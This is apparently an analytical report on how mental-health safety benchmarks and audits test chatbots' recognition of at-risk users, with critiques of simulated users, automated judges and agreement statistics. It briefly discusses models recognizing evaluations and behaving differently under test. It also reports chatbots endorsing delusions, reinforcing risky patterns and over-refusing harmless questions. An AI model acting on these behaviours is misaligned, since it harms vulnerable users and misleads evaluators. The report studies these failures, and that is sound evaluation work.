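If training had taught a model to be especially careful when a conversation looked like a safety test, its score would overstate how carefully it treats real users. The score could also be too low, if the model treated the user as fictional and replied without concern. In both cases the reply would depend on the model recognizing an evaluation, but a grader who saw only the reply would attribute it to the model's assessment of the user.

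Comparing test items with ordinary conversations cannot show on its own whether a model detected that it was being tested. Suppose a model expresses concern in 90 of 100 short test conversations, but in only 60 of 100 long chats about a spreadsheet that contain the same disclosure. It may have detected the tests, or the disclosure may be harder to notice among the formulas. A better experiment would keep the disclosure and its position the same and change only features that suggest an evaluation, such as the formatting or an unnatural transition.

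OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats, which it used to make its simulated users more lifelike. More realistic conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it may still be able to recognize a simulated user who seems real to a human reader.

### When only the reply matters

Users see only a chatbot's replies, so a safety claim about its behavior doesn't require evidence of recognition, provided the test covers the conditions in which people will use the chatbot. A woman who calls a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion is no worse off if a keyword filter triggered the suggestion. Similarly, a developer can show that a chatbot reliably withholds dangerous information from everyone who asks without knowing what it recognizes about each person. The developer would still have to account for the harm to people with a legitimate reason to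 ask.

The objection is weaker when the right reply depends on the user. A chatbot should help a retiring employee write a farewell note but should not do the same for a suicidal one, so always helping or always refusing would fail one of them. To serve both, it has to respond to evidence of the difference, which is what recognition means here. Recognition also matters for predicting replies that nobody has tested. A keyword filter might pass every item in a benchmark and then miss a user who describes the same intention in other words.

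Developers also need to know why a reply failed. If a model wrote the note about the cat because it missed the woman's distress, it needs to get better at recognizing such signs. If it recognized her distress and wrote the note anyway, more training in detection would probably change little, and the developer would need to change how the model weighs a user's request against the risk. A single grade for the reply would not distinguish these two failures. K-Bench partly separates them by scoring a model's judgment of risk apart from how it explores that risk with the user.

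## Simulated users and automated judges

A benchmark can test a chatbot in a whole conversation instead of on a fixed message. Its designers write a persona, for example a 34-year-old woman who has just left her husband, is at high risk of suicide and rarely talks about it. A language model plays her, exchanging messages with the chatbot under test for perhaps 20 turns. Another language model, the automated judge, then reads the transcript and grades the chatbot against a rubric.

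The simulated woman is at high risk by definition, so her label can't be wrong. But the chatbot receives only what the model playing her writes. If she sounds merely tired, the chatbot has little to recognize, and if she announces a plan in her first message, the test is too easy. The benchmark's validity therefore depends on whether the model expresses her risk as a real person would.

### Three benchmarks and who built them

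Staff at Spring Health, a mental health company in New York, built VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. An automated judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive and respects the limits of an AI. On each of these five dimensions, the judge starts with the most serious failings, and the first one it finds determines the rating.

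In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with SIM-VAIL, which uses 30 personas that push for a bad answer. Each persona combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intentions, such as getting permission for something risky. One persona is a depressed user who calls serious distress "just stress" and invites the chatbot to agree. The researchers ran each persona three times against the nine chatbots, and the automated judge flagged concerning behavior with nearly every persona. This behavior tended to build up over the conversation, which a single-message test could not have shown.

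The team published the final version in Nature Medicine as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. Becker's Behavioral Health, in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (2026), lists the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI among the developers' institutions. Microsoft makes the Copilot chatbot, which was not one of the nine.

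K-Bench comes mainly from the University of Roehampton and Kivira Health, which funded the software and whose chief technology officer co-led the study. Vowels and colleagues started from accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. They expanded these into a library of 14,400 cases described by up to 122 variables. The benchmark uses a fixed set of 200 cases, 40 of them with no risk. The team tested 33 models with different prompts and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 configurations and 25,000 conversations.

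| | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Suicide risk | Five psychological vulnerabilities | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse |
| Personas | 100 | 30 | 200 |
| Maximum length | 30 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
| Clinicians' check | 6 clinicians, 90 conversations | 27 doctors, 375 single exchanges | 6 clinicians, 151 conversations |

### Why designers simulate users

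Belli and colleagues considered scripted conversations and human role-players as alternatives to simulated users. Scripted conversations can't respond to what the chatbot says. Role-players avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and asking them to play someone in crisis raises ethical questions. A simulated evaluation of one chatbot costs about $220, so a developer can repeat it for every new version without exposing anyone in crisis to an untested chatbot.

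Simulation also gives researchers control, because they can test every chatbot with the same personas and replay a conversation with one message changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues replayed conversations this way after a reviewer questioned their claim that users and chatbots draw each other into harmful loops. The reviewer pointed out that a chatbot might escalate regardless of what the user said.

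The team took about 500 conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the original conversation, and its fifth was still 0.42 points lower. Researchers can rerun a simulated conversation in this way, but not a real crisis. However, the simulated user still had instructions to push for a bad answer, so the experiment shows much less about how a real person would react to the safer reply.

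### Whether the users express what they were assigned

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. Three language models took turns playing the users, and three chatbots replied, in 90 conversations. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated the conversations, three to each conversation. They also judged the simulated user's level of suicide risk and openness about it without being told what the designers had assigned. The results below leave out the ratings of one clinician who had helped write the personas.

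The clinicians' risk ratings matched the assigned level in 149 of 208 cases (72%). In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician rated the risk lower than assigned. A user assigned a high risk may therefore look low-risk to a chatbot that has access only to the conversation.

Openness, which the designers had set at low, moderate or high, came across much less reliably. The clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level in only 65 of 178 cases (37%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces confidence that the benchmark can represent guarded users, who are the hardest to recognize. A chatbot's score on the "low disclosure" personas would therefore be weak evidence of how it treats people who hold back.

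VERA-MH adds to the problem by excluding conversations in which the user says nothing that indicates risk. The judge marks them "not relevant", and they don't count toward the chatbot's results. This is fair when the chatbot had nothing to notice, but a high-risk user may not disclose her risk because the chatbot never asked how she was, and the results then don't reflect that omission.

Even if each persona is believable, the group may also be unusual. Belli and colleagues assigned every trait except risk level randomly and independently, and clinicians then checked the list. In real people, traits such as isolation, money trouble and past suicidal thoughts tend to occur together. A chatbot that relies on such combinations might do worse on these personas than on real users, or better if the random combinations stand out.

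### What realism ratings can show

The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns, and 3 for how they communicated. Raters said the users repeated themselves, and the team has since changed the software to give the models a memory of what they have already said.

SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better, with an average of 4.14 out of 5 from 27 doctors, who called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. But each doctor saw one user message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't notice repetition or a depressed user whose mood changed implausibly between turns. The doctors were also told that a language model had written the user's side, and were asked not to penalize references to earlier messages. Of the 11 doctors whose specialty appears in the supplement to *A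 clinically validated framework*, six were family doctors and none was listed as a psychiatrist.

It is also unclear what the raters should compare the messages with. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know therapy sessions best, and that people write to chatbots more directly than they talk to therapists. Most clinicians have probably read few of suicidal people's conversations with chatbots, so a message may seem realistic to them because it fits a textbook description.

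K-Bench avoids this problem by comparing its simulated patients' conversations with 50 spoken conversations between real users and Amanda, a chatbot for people with depression or anxiety. Vowels and colleagues cut both sets of conversations into passages of about 20 words, converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how close the simulated passages were to the real ones. They found substantial overlap and concluded that the simulated patients were realistic.

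The original studies of Amanda did not let people who presented with risk continue, so none of the 50 real conversations involved risk. The results section describes the simulated conversations as no-risk too, but the methods section describes a mixture in which four out of five patients had a risk. Either way, the comparison supports the realism of K-Bench's 40 no-risk cases more than that of the 160 cases on which its safety scores depend.

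The measure also does not account for the order of a conversation. A patient who reveals a plan in the first message and one who hints at it for 15 turns could produce similar sets of 20-word passages. Overlap in vocabulary also does not guarantee that results will transfer. Ernala and colleagues found that a classifier failed on patients whose language closely resembled its training data. K-Bench's clinicians rated whether patients' responses were realistic, which would be more direct evidence, but Vowels and colleagues left those ratings for future analyses.

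Designers can make simulated users more realistic by drawing on real use. Transluce, for example, based its simulated users partly on anonymized patterns from real chats. Outsiders can check realism if the conversations are public. Spring Health has released VERA-MH's code, conversations and clinician ratings, which risks letting developers train their chatbots to pass. K-Bench's designers keep their cases and transcripts private to prevent this, so other researchers can't judge how realistic its simulated patients are.

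### Near-perfect recognition and uneven questioning

K-Bench scores seven dimensions from 0 to 100. Its combined-risk score uses two of them, clinical judgment and risk exploration. Clinical judgment covers recognizing and interpreting a risk, while risk exploration covers asking about factors such as immediacy, history and sources of protection. Across the 125 configurations, clinical judgment averaged 99.8 and risk exploration averaged 79.9, with exploration scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1.

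An average of 99.8 could mean that almost every model recognizes these risks, or that the simulated patients make them obvious. The choice of cases gives some support to the second explanation. Of the 160 cases with a risk, 89 involved an imminent one, which typically means a clear intention, a plan or access to means, and only 15 were low severity. In 121 cases, the patient had at least two of the four risks. A model that reads 20 turns with such a patient has many chances to notice a risk.

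The low-severity cases were not harder, with an average overall score of 96.8, compared with 96.4 for imminent cases. But 15 cases is a small sample, and the overall score includes qualities such as supportiveness, on which nearly every model did well. As in VERA-MH, the scoring also leaves out any risk that the judge can't detect in the transcript.

VERA-MH's clinicians found a similar gap between noticing a risk and asking about it. In 270 ratings, they marked chatbots down 4 times for failing to respond to signs of risk and 144 times for failing to ask whether the user was safe or had suicidal thoughts. Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection dimension alone to measure how accurately a chatbot detects risk.

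Exploration separates the models better, but it reflects more than recognition. Vowels and colleagues also tested models with a "therapeutic" prompt, which asked for brief, user-led conversation and did not authorize proactive screening for risk. In 61 matched comparisons, this prompt lowered the combined-risk score 37 times and raised it 24 times. A model that followed the prompt and asked fewer questions could lose points even if it recognized the risk just as well. A chatbot that is asking about violence at home may also reach the 20-turn limit before it can ask about suicide.

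### One model as patient and judge

For K-Bench's leaderboard, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, played every patient and judged every conversation. Vowels and colleagues tried four models as patients, found them about equally realistic by their measure, and chose GPT-4o because it cost less.

Using GPT-4o as both patient and judge could hide a blind spot shared by the two roles. If GPT-4o tends to express suicidal intent in a few conventional phrases, it will write those phrases as the patient and easily recognize them as the judge. The leaderboard would then not measure how chatbots respond to people who express the same intent in other ways. The clinicians' ratings provide an outside check on GPT-4o's judgments, but not on how realistically it simulates a suicidal person's language. In Bentley and colleagues' study, by contrast, three models played the users and four served as judges.

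Judges may also favor their own writing. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers raised this concern, and Weilnhammer and colleagues had four of the tested chatbots also act as judges. On the ten-point scale for concerning behavior, the models rated their own replies 0.9 points lower on average than the other three judges did. The difference was 1.8 points for Grok 4 and 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the team compared judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, it found no general leniency toward other models from the same company. K-Bench did not test GPT-4o itself, so this bias is a smaller concern there than the patient's narrow range of expression.

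### Comparing a judge with a consensus

All three teams report that their automated judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, or better. The figures come from different kinds of comparison:

| Benchmark and measure | Two clinicians | Judge and one clinician | Judge and clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | | 0.81 |
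| VERA-MH, same rating | 83.0% | 82.8% | |
| SIM-VAIL, correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 | |
| K-Bench, same rating | 89.4% | | 94.2% |

Vowels and colleagues conclude that K-Bench's judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But the judge's percentage is its agreement with the clinicians' consensus, whereas the clinicians' percentage is their agreement with each other. Either clinician in a pair may have made a careless mistake. The consensus has fewer mistakes because it takes the most common rating from at least three clinicians, and two researchers reviewed the disputed ratings. Any rater will therefore agree more often with the consensus than with a single clinician.

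A simplified calculation shows that nearly all of the judge's advantage could come from comparing it with a consensus rather than with a single clinician. Suppose every item has a yes-or-no answer, and each clinician is right 94.4% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two clinicians would then agree on 89.4% of items, as in K-Bench. The majority of three would be right 99.1% of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate clinician would agree with that majority on 93.6% of items.

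In VERA-MH, GPT-4o as the judge agreed with clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a good result. The judge gave the same rating as a clinician 82.8% of the time, and two clinicians gave the same rating 83.0% of the time. This pairwise comparison is fairer than comparing the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus (0.81) to the agreement between clinicians (0.77), which gives the judge an apparent advantage.

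The judges were less reliable on the ratings that matter most for safety. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" for 106 ratings, and the four judges each missed between 16 and 24 of them. When the clinicians disagreed with each other, it was most often between the best rating and the worst, because one failing is enough to turn "best practice" into "high potential for harm".

SIM-VAIL compared its judge with individual doctors, so the judge's correlation with doctors is more comparable to the doctors' correlation with each other. But the doctors' correlation was low, and it was estimated from only 104 exchanges that at least two of them rated. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which includes the judge's 0.49. The study is therefore weak evidence that the judge agrees with doctors more than they agree with each other.

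### What K-Bench's 94.2% leaves out

The 94.2% figure covers the seven scored dimensions but not the four questions about which risks the patient has and how severe they are. Those questions require the judge itself to recognize vulnerability, and it did less well on them. It matched the consensus on 86.5% of the items about identifying risks and 82.5% of those about severity. On the severity of suicide risk, it matched the consensus 77.5% of the time.

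Clinicians had even more trouble with that last question, giving the same answer only 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements about severity were between neighboring levels, especially "high" and "imminent", which can be the difference between suggesting an appointment and calling an ambulance. K-Bench is therefore more convincing as a test of whether a chatbot notices that a patient is suicidal than of whether it judges the urgency correctly.

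The transcripts behind the 94.2% may also have been easier to judge than most. The team selected the 151 conversations by hand, leaving out any that gave no interpretable opportunity to evaluate the chatbot. Vowels and colleagues describe no such selection for the leaderboard's 25,000 conversations. They also held back some transcripts while tuning the judge's prompt, but don't report agreement on those transcripts separately.

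### High agreement when almost everything passes

Two clinicians agreed on 98.2% of K-Bench's clinical judgment items, and the automated judge matched the consensus on all 1,270. High agreement can mislead when nearly every reply gets the same grade, as with DistressBench's disclaimers. K-Bench does not report kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each pass 980 of 1,000 items and agree on 982:

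| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 971 | 9 | 980 |
| First rater fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

If the two raters had each passed 98% of items at random, they would have agreed on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.982 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.54, well below what the raw agreement of 98.2% suggests. Of the 20 items that the first rater failed, the second failed only 11. If the test is meant to find unsafe replies, those 20 items matter more than the 971 that both raters passed.

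The same problem affects the judge's perfect agreement. If the consensus had passed all 1,270 items, a judge that passed everything would also have matched it every time. To show that the judge can detect failures, researchers would need to include enough bad replies and report how many it flagged.

### From agreement to validity

As with PRIMATE's labels, raters can agree closely when they apply a wrong rule. Suppose a rubric requires a chatbot to give a crisis line's number in every reply. A user who has seen the number ten times may feel dismissed and stop writing, yet an automated judge and six clinicians could still agree perfectly on which replies contain it. Their agreement would show that the scores are reliable, but not that they measure safety.

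The validation studies gave clinicians limited room to disagree with the rubrics themselves. Bentley and colleagues recruited all their raters from the company that wrote the rubric, trained them, and discussed progress with them after each set of 30 conversations. K-Bench's raters practiced on five transcripts and received feedback on how well they had followed the rubric. SIM-VAIL's doctors were more independent, but their instructions listed what made a reply safe or concerning. Such training is a reasonable way to get consistent ratings. Clinical guidelines and outside experts helped shape VERA-MH's and K-Bench's rubrics, which supports the choice of rules but is not evidence that chatbots do more good by following them.

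Establishing validity therefore requires evidence from outside the rubric. Researchers could ask clinicians who have never seen the rubric to rank the same conversations from safest to most dangerous. They could also follow users to see whether those who talked to higher-scoring chatbots were more likely to seek help, though this would take much longer. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures neither help-seeking nor changes in symptoms.

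The simulated users also need to be checked against real ones. For example, researchers could score ten chatbots on simulated conversations, then have clinicians rate the same chatbots on real transcripts like those DelusionEval uses. If both methods ranked the chatbots similarly, the simulated scores would be evidence of how the chatbots treat real people. If the rankings differed, the cause could be either the simulated users or the automated judge, and having clinicians rate the simulated conversations would help show which. Bentley and colleagues write that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH's results carry over to real conversations.

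## Real conversations, rare cases and missed cases

People at risk are a minority of general chatbot users but make up most of the cases in the benchmarks. Ninety of VERA-MH's 100 personas and 160 of K-Bench's 200 cases involve a risk, and every user in DistressBench is in distress. Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, falls as a condition becomes rarer, so a system's flags may be correct far less often in ordinary use than in these tests.

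Suppose a system flags 90% of users at risk and leaves 99% of other users unflagged. The table shows what it would do with a million users in three settings:

| Setting | Users at risk | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half at risk | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| Mental health app, 3% at risk | 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| General chatbot, 0.15% at risk | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |

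For half of the flags in the last row to be correct, specificity would have to be nearly 99.9%, which a small test can't establish. If the system flagged none of the 500 ordinary users in a test, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be 0.6%, and its positive predictive value on the general chatbot would then be only 18%. Designers would need to test about 2,200 ordinary users with no false flags to show that most flags would be correct.

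Whether 12% is good enough depends on what action follows a flag. Showing a helpline number to eight people to reach one who needs it does little harm, but sending the police to eight homes would do serious harm.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every setting, but both depend on how hard the cases are. Spectrum bias is the error that results when a test's mix of easy and hard cases differs from the mix in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognizes 98% of users who state their distress openly and 63% of those who only imply it. With DistressBench's mix, in which users state their distress openly in 77% of conversations, the model's sensitivity would be 90%. If only 40% of real users in distress were that open, its sensitivity would fall to 77%. Specificity can fall for the same reason. A system that never flags people who ask about recipes may often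 flag novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives who write about suicide.

### How many ChatGPT users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

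These are estimates of what people disclose, not of how many are ill or in danger. The 0.15% leaves out anyone who hides suicidal thoughts or only hints at them, and it may include people who wrote something alarming for another reason.

The estimates also depend on the system that detects the signs. A detector with a specificity of 99% would flag 1% of users even if none of them were suicidal, nearly seven times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI must therefore have used a much more specific method or corrected its counts, but the post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. If 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, the true share could be quite different:

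| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.15% | 0.28% |

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its prevalence estimates, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company also said that its safeguards had sometimes failed to block content, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. If the detector behind the prevalence estimates had a similar tendency, those estimates would be too low.

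OpenAI estimates that an update reduced undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. To measure this, it first had to find the relevant conversations. If its detector mostly finds explicit statements, the estimate shows little about replies to users who only hint at suicide or self-harm.

### Four test sets and 20,000 conversations with Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared published tests with real use of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers first gave Ash and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models four sets of test prompts, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

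The first set was McBain's 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. The table gives the share of direct answers:

| Clinicians' rating of the question's risk | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 26.6% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high | 0.17% | 0% | 13.67% | 0.17% |

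In Stamatis and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 answered less often at each higher level of risk, while Ash avoided even harmless questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. These results don't support their conclusion that Ash adjusts its directness to risk more appropriately than the general models.

Their abstract also presents Ash's overall rate of direct answers, 11.27%, as a rate of "enabling or harmful content". But 293 of Ash's 338 direct answers were to four requests for help, including one from someone worried about a suicidal friend. Because the measure counts this advice as harmful, it can't show which chatbot is safer.

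The second set, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is better evidence for Ash. It consists of requests for harmful material about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. On the self-harm and suicide prompts, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for GPT-5.1. When the user added that the material was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. All the published counts of harmful GPT replies are multiples of ten, which suggests that they come from fewer separate replies than the 1,000 reported for each topic. On the other two sets, every model was safe at least 98.9% of the time, so those sets could hardly distinguish between the models.

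The team then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data. In real use, the chatbot can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can show a helpline banner. A language-model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

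| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flags needed, out of four | 1 | 3 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

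The psychologists found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-harm. In one, the user mentioned it only as "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked the user out of self-harm without giving a number, and the user later thanked it. Stamatis and colleagues reasonably call these edge cases.

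Stamatis and colleagues calculated their failure rate of 0.38% by dividing 3 failures by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, although MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) described them all as flagged for high risk. Even if all 456 unreviewed conversations involved a risk, only 536 of the 800 would, and the failure rate would be 0.56%. Stamatis and colleagues also give the rate as 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. On that measure, a chatbot that never offered anyone crisis resources would have failed in only 2.7% of conversations.

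Two safeguards worked better than one. The classifier missed 80 of the 536 conversations (15%), but the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of those. In one case that few benchmark designers would have thought of, a user had told Ash about a private code in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

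### Conversations that nobody reviewed

If doctors biopsy only the patients with suspicious scans, they won't find the cancers that the scans missed, so the scans will seem to detect every cancer. This is called verification bias, and it arises when a test's result determines who is checked against the reference standard.

The psychologists in the Ash study read 344 conversations, all chosen by the judge, and none of the 19,200 that the judge had not flagged often enough to count. If the judge and the classifier both missed a suicidal user, the conversation is not counted as a failure, whatever Ash replied. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound.

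The true rate could be much higher. If 1 in 200 of the 19,200 conversations involved a risk, there would be 96 more cases. If Ash had offered crisis resources in none of them, the failure rate would be 99 out of 632, or 16%. Ash probably did better than that, since it caught most of the cases the classifier missed. But cases that two systems miss are likely to be subtle, and a third system may miss them too.

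The judge's instructions make some misses likely. They warn that false alarms are "deeply harmful" and give "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" as an example of a statement that needs no flag when it reflects distress about a situation. They generally rule out flagging users who mention a wish to die but deny any intention and are seeking help. They also state that the classifier had not flagged the conversation, but it had flagged at least 456 of the conversations the judge reviewed. It is unclear how this error affected the judge's decisions.

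The change in the review rule between the two batches could also have hidden failures. All three failures came from the September batch, when the psychologists reviewed a conversation if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. Under December's rule, they would not have seen any of the three that the judge had flagged only once or twice.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations would reduce the uncertainty. If psychologists read 600 and found no risk, the true share of unflagged conversations that show risk could still plausibly be 0.5%, or 96 conversations. If they read 3,000 and found none, the share would be at most about 0.1%, or 19 conversations.

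Stamatis and colleagues report that failure rates were far higher on the test sets than in real use. But the test sets mostly measured whether the chatbot, without the classifier, gave harmful or direct answers. The audit of real use measured whether users at risk received crisis resources from either the chatbot or the classifier. Ash could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the comparison doesn't show that the test sets exaggerate danger. The audit also covered people who had chosen a mental health app, and no users of the GPT models.

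### Conversations from people who reported harm

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) starts with real conversations that went wrong. Its chat logs come from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their use of chatbots. From the 391,562 messages in these logs, the team selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot or the conversation showed a behavior of interest. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

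A model under test receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The test then discards that reply and continues from the original transcript. An automated judge checks for 16 behaviors, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings and discouraging self-harm. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate (kappa 0.57).

Every model showed less delusional behavior than the original chatbots, but the models differed widely. The rate was 86% in the original transcripts, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models did not always do better. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

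GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet its rate fell from 86% to 50% when the team reran it on the same excerpts. Selection probably explains part of this drop. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in half of its replies, and researchers keep only the conversations where it did. When they rerun the model, it will endorse the delusion about half the time and seem to have improved by 50 percentage points. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories of earlier chats that the test lacks, in which case DelusionEval may underestimate the problem in real use.

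DelusionEval is good evidence that current models still behave badly in conversations like these. It can't show how often such conversations occur, because the researchers selected the people and the excerpts for harm. Like DistressBench, it can't measure false alarms, because it has no comparison group of users who were well.

Eighteen people are also a small sample, however many excerpts they provide. One participant contributed 99 excerpts and another 3, though leaving out any one participant did not reverse the main comparisons between models. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of people harmed by chatbots, a pattern none of them showed could still affect up to 15% of such people.

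Real excerpts can be artificial in other ways. The tested model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might never have written itself. To protect privacy, the team replaced names with invented ones. These sometimes included professional titles that looked out of place and could have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests

OpenAI tests new models on difficult conversations before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model:

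| Evaluation | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

Language models grade the replies, and according to OpenAI, the main measure is whether a reply avoids content that its policies disallow. A reply can pass without showing that the model recognized the user's vulnerability. In its post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported a larger improvement for suicide and self-harm, with the share of replies that complied with its desired behavior rising from 77% to 91%, so the size of the gain depends on the evaluation.

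Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, they judged 52% fewer replies undesirable from the October model than from GPT-4o. But clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If a fifth were, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. Readers can't tell how reliable the ratings were without knowing what proportion of replies were judged undesirable.

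OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A score of 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users receive a bad reply. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its offline tests as closer to a "worst case" and says they typically use long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Choosing conversations that earlier models handled badly can also exaggerate a new model's improvement, as the GPT-4o result in DelusionEval suggests.

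OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that passes notes about earlier signs of danger from one conversation to another. In simulated suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses increased by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gave only these relative gains, but since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier system must have responded safely in at most two-thirds of the long conversations.

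OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports "significant gains" on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. These conversations come closer to testing unprompted recognition than explicit messages do. OpenAI tested the model both with and without safety information from the user's other conversations.

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test for which the company wrote three kinds of artificial messages: messages showing clear risk, harmless requests such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous messages such as fiction or indirect distress. Anthropic acknowledges that the right response to the ambiguous messages is not always clear, so a score on them depends heavily on the company's own judgment.

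Anthropic runs these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that its Claude app adds to every conversation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the app's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. The fix protects people who use the app, but not necessarily people who reach the same model through other companies' products, so a score for the app may overstate the safety of those products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also found that the app's instructions improved responses to harmful requests in general, so a score for the model alone may understate the safety of the app.

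## What psychometric and diagnostic standards would require

Psychologists have detailed rules about the evidence a test needs before anyone relies on it. In the United States, the main source is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Its opening chapter, *Validity*, agrees with Messick and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". In the chapter's example, a school district tests children and keeps low scorers out of kindergarten. Even if the scores accurately predict who will do well there, the policy may be wrong, because low scorers might benefit most from attending.

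### Four uses of a recognition score

A system might likewise identify suicidal users correctly without the company's response doing them any good. The evidence a company needs depends on what it plans to do with a flag or a score:

| Use | What must be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users for a fuller assessment | The system misses few vulnerable users | Sensitivity and specificity against clinical interviews |
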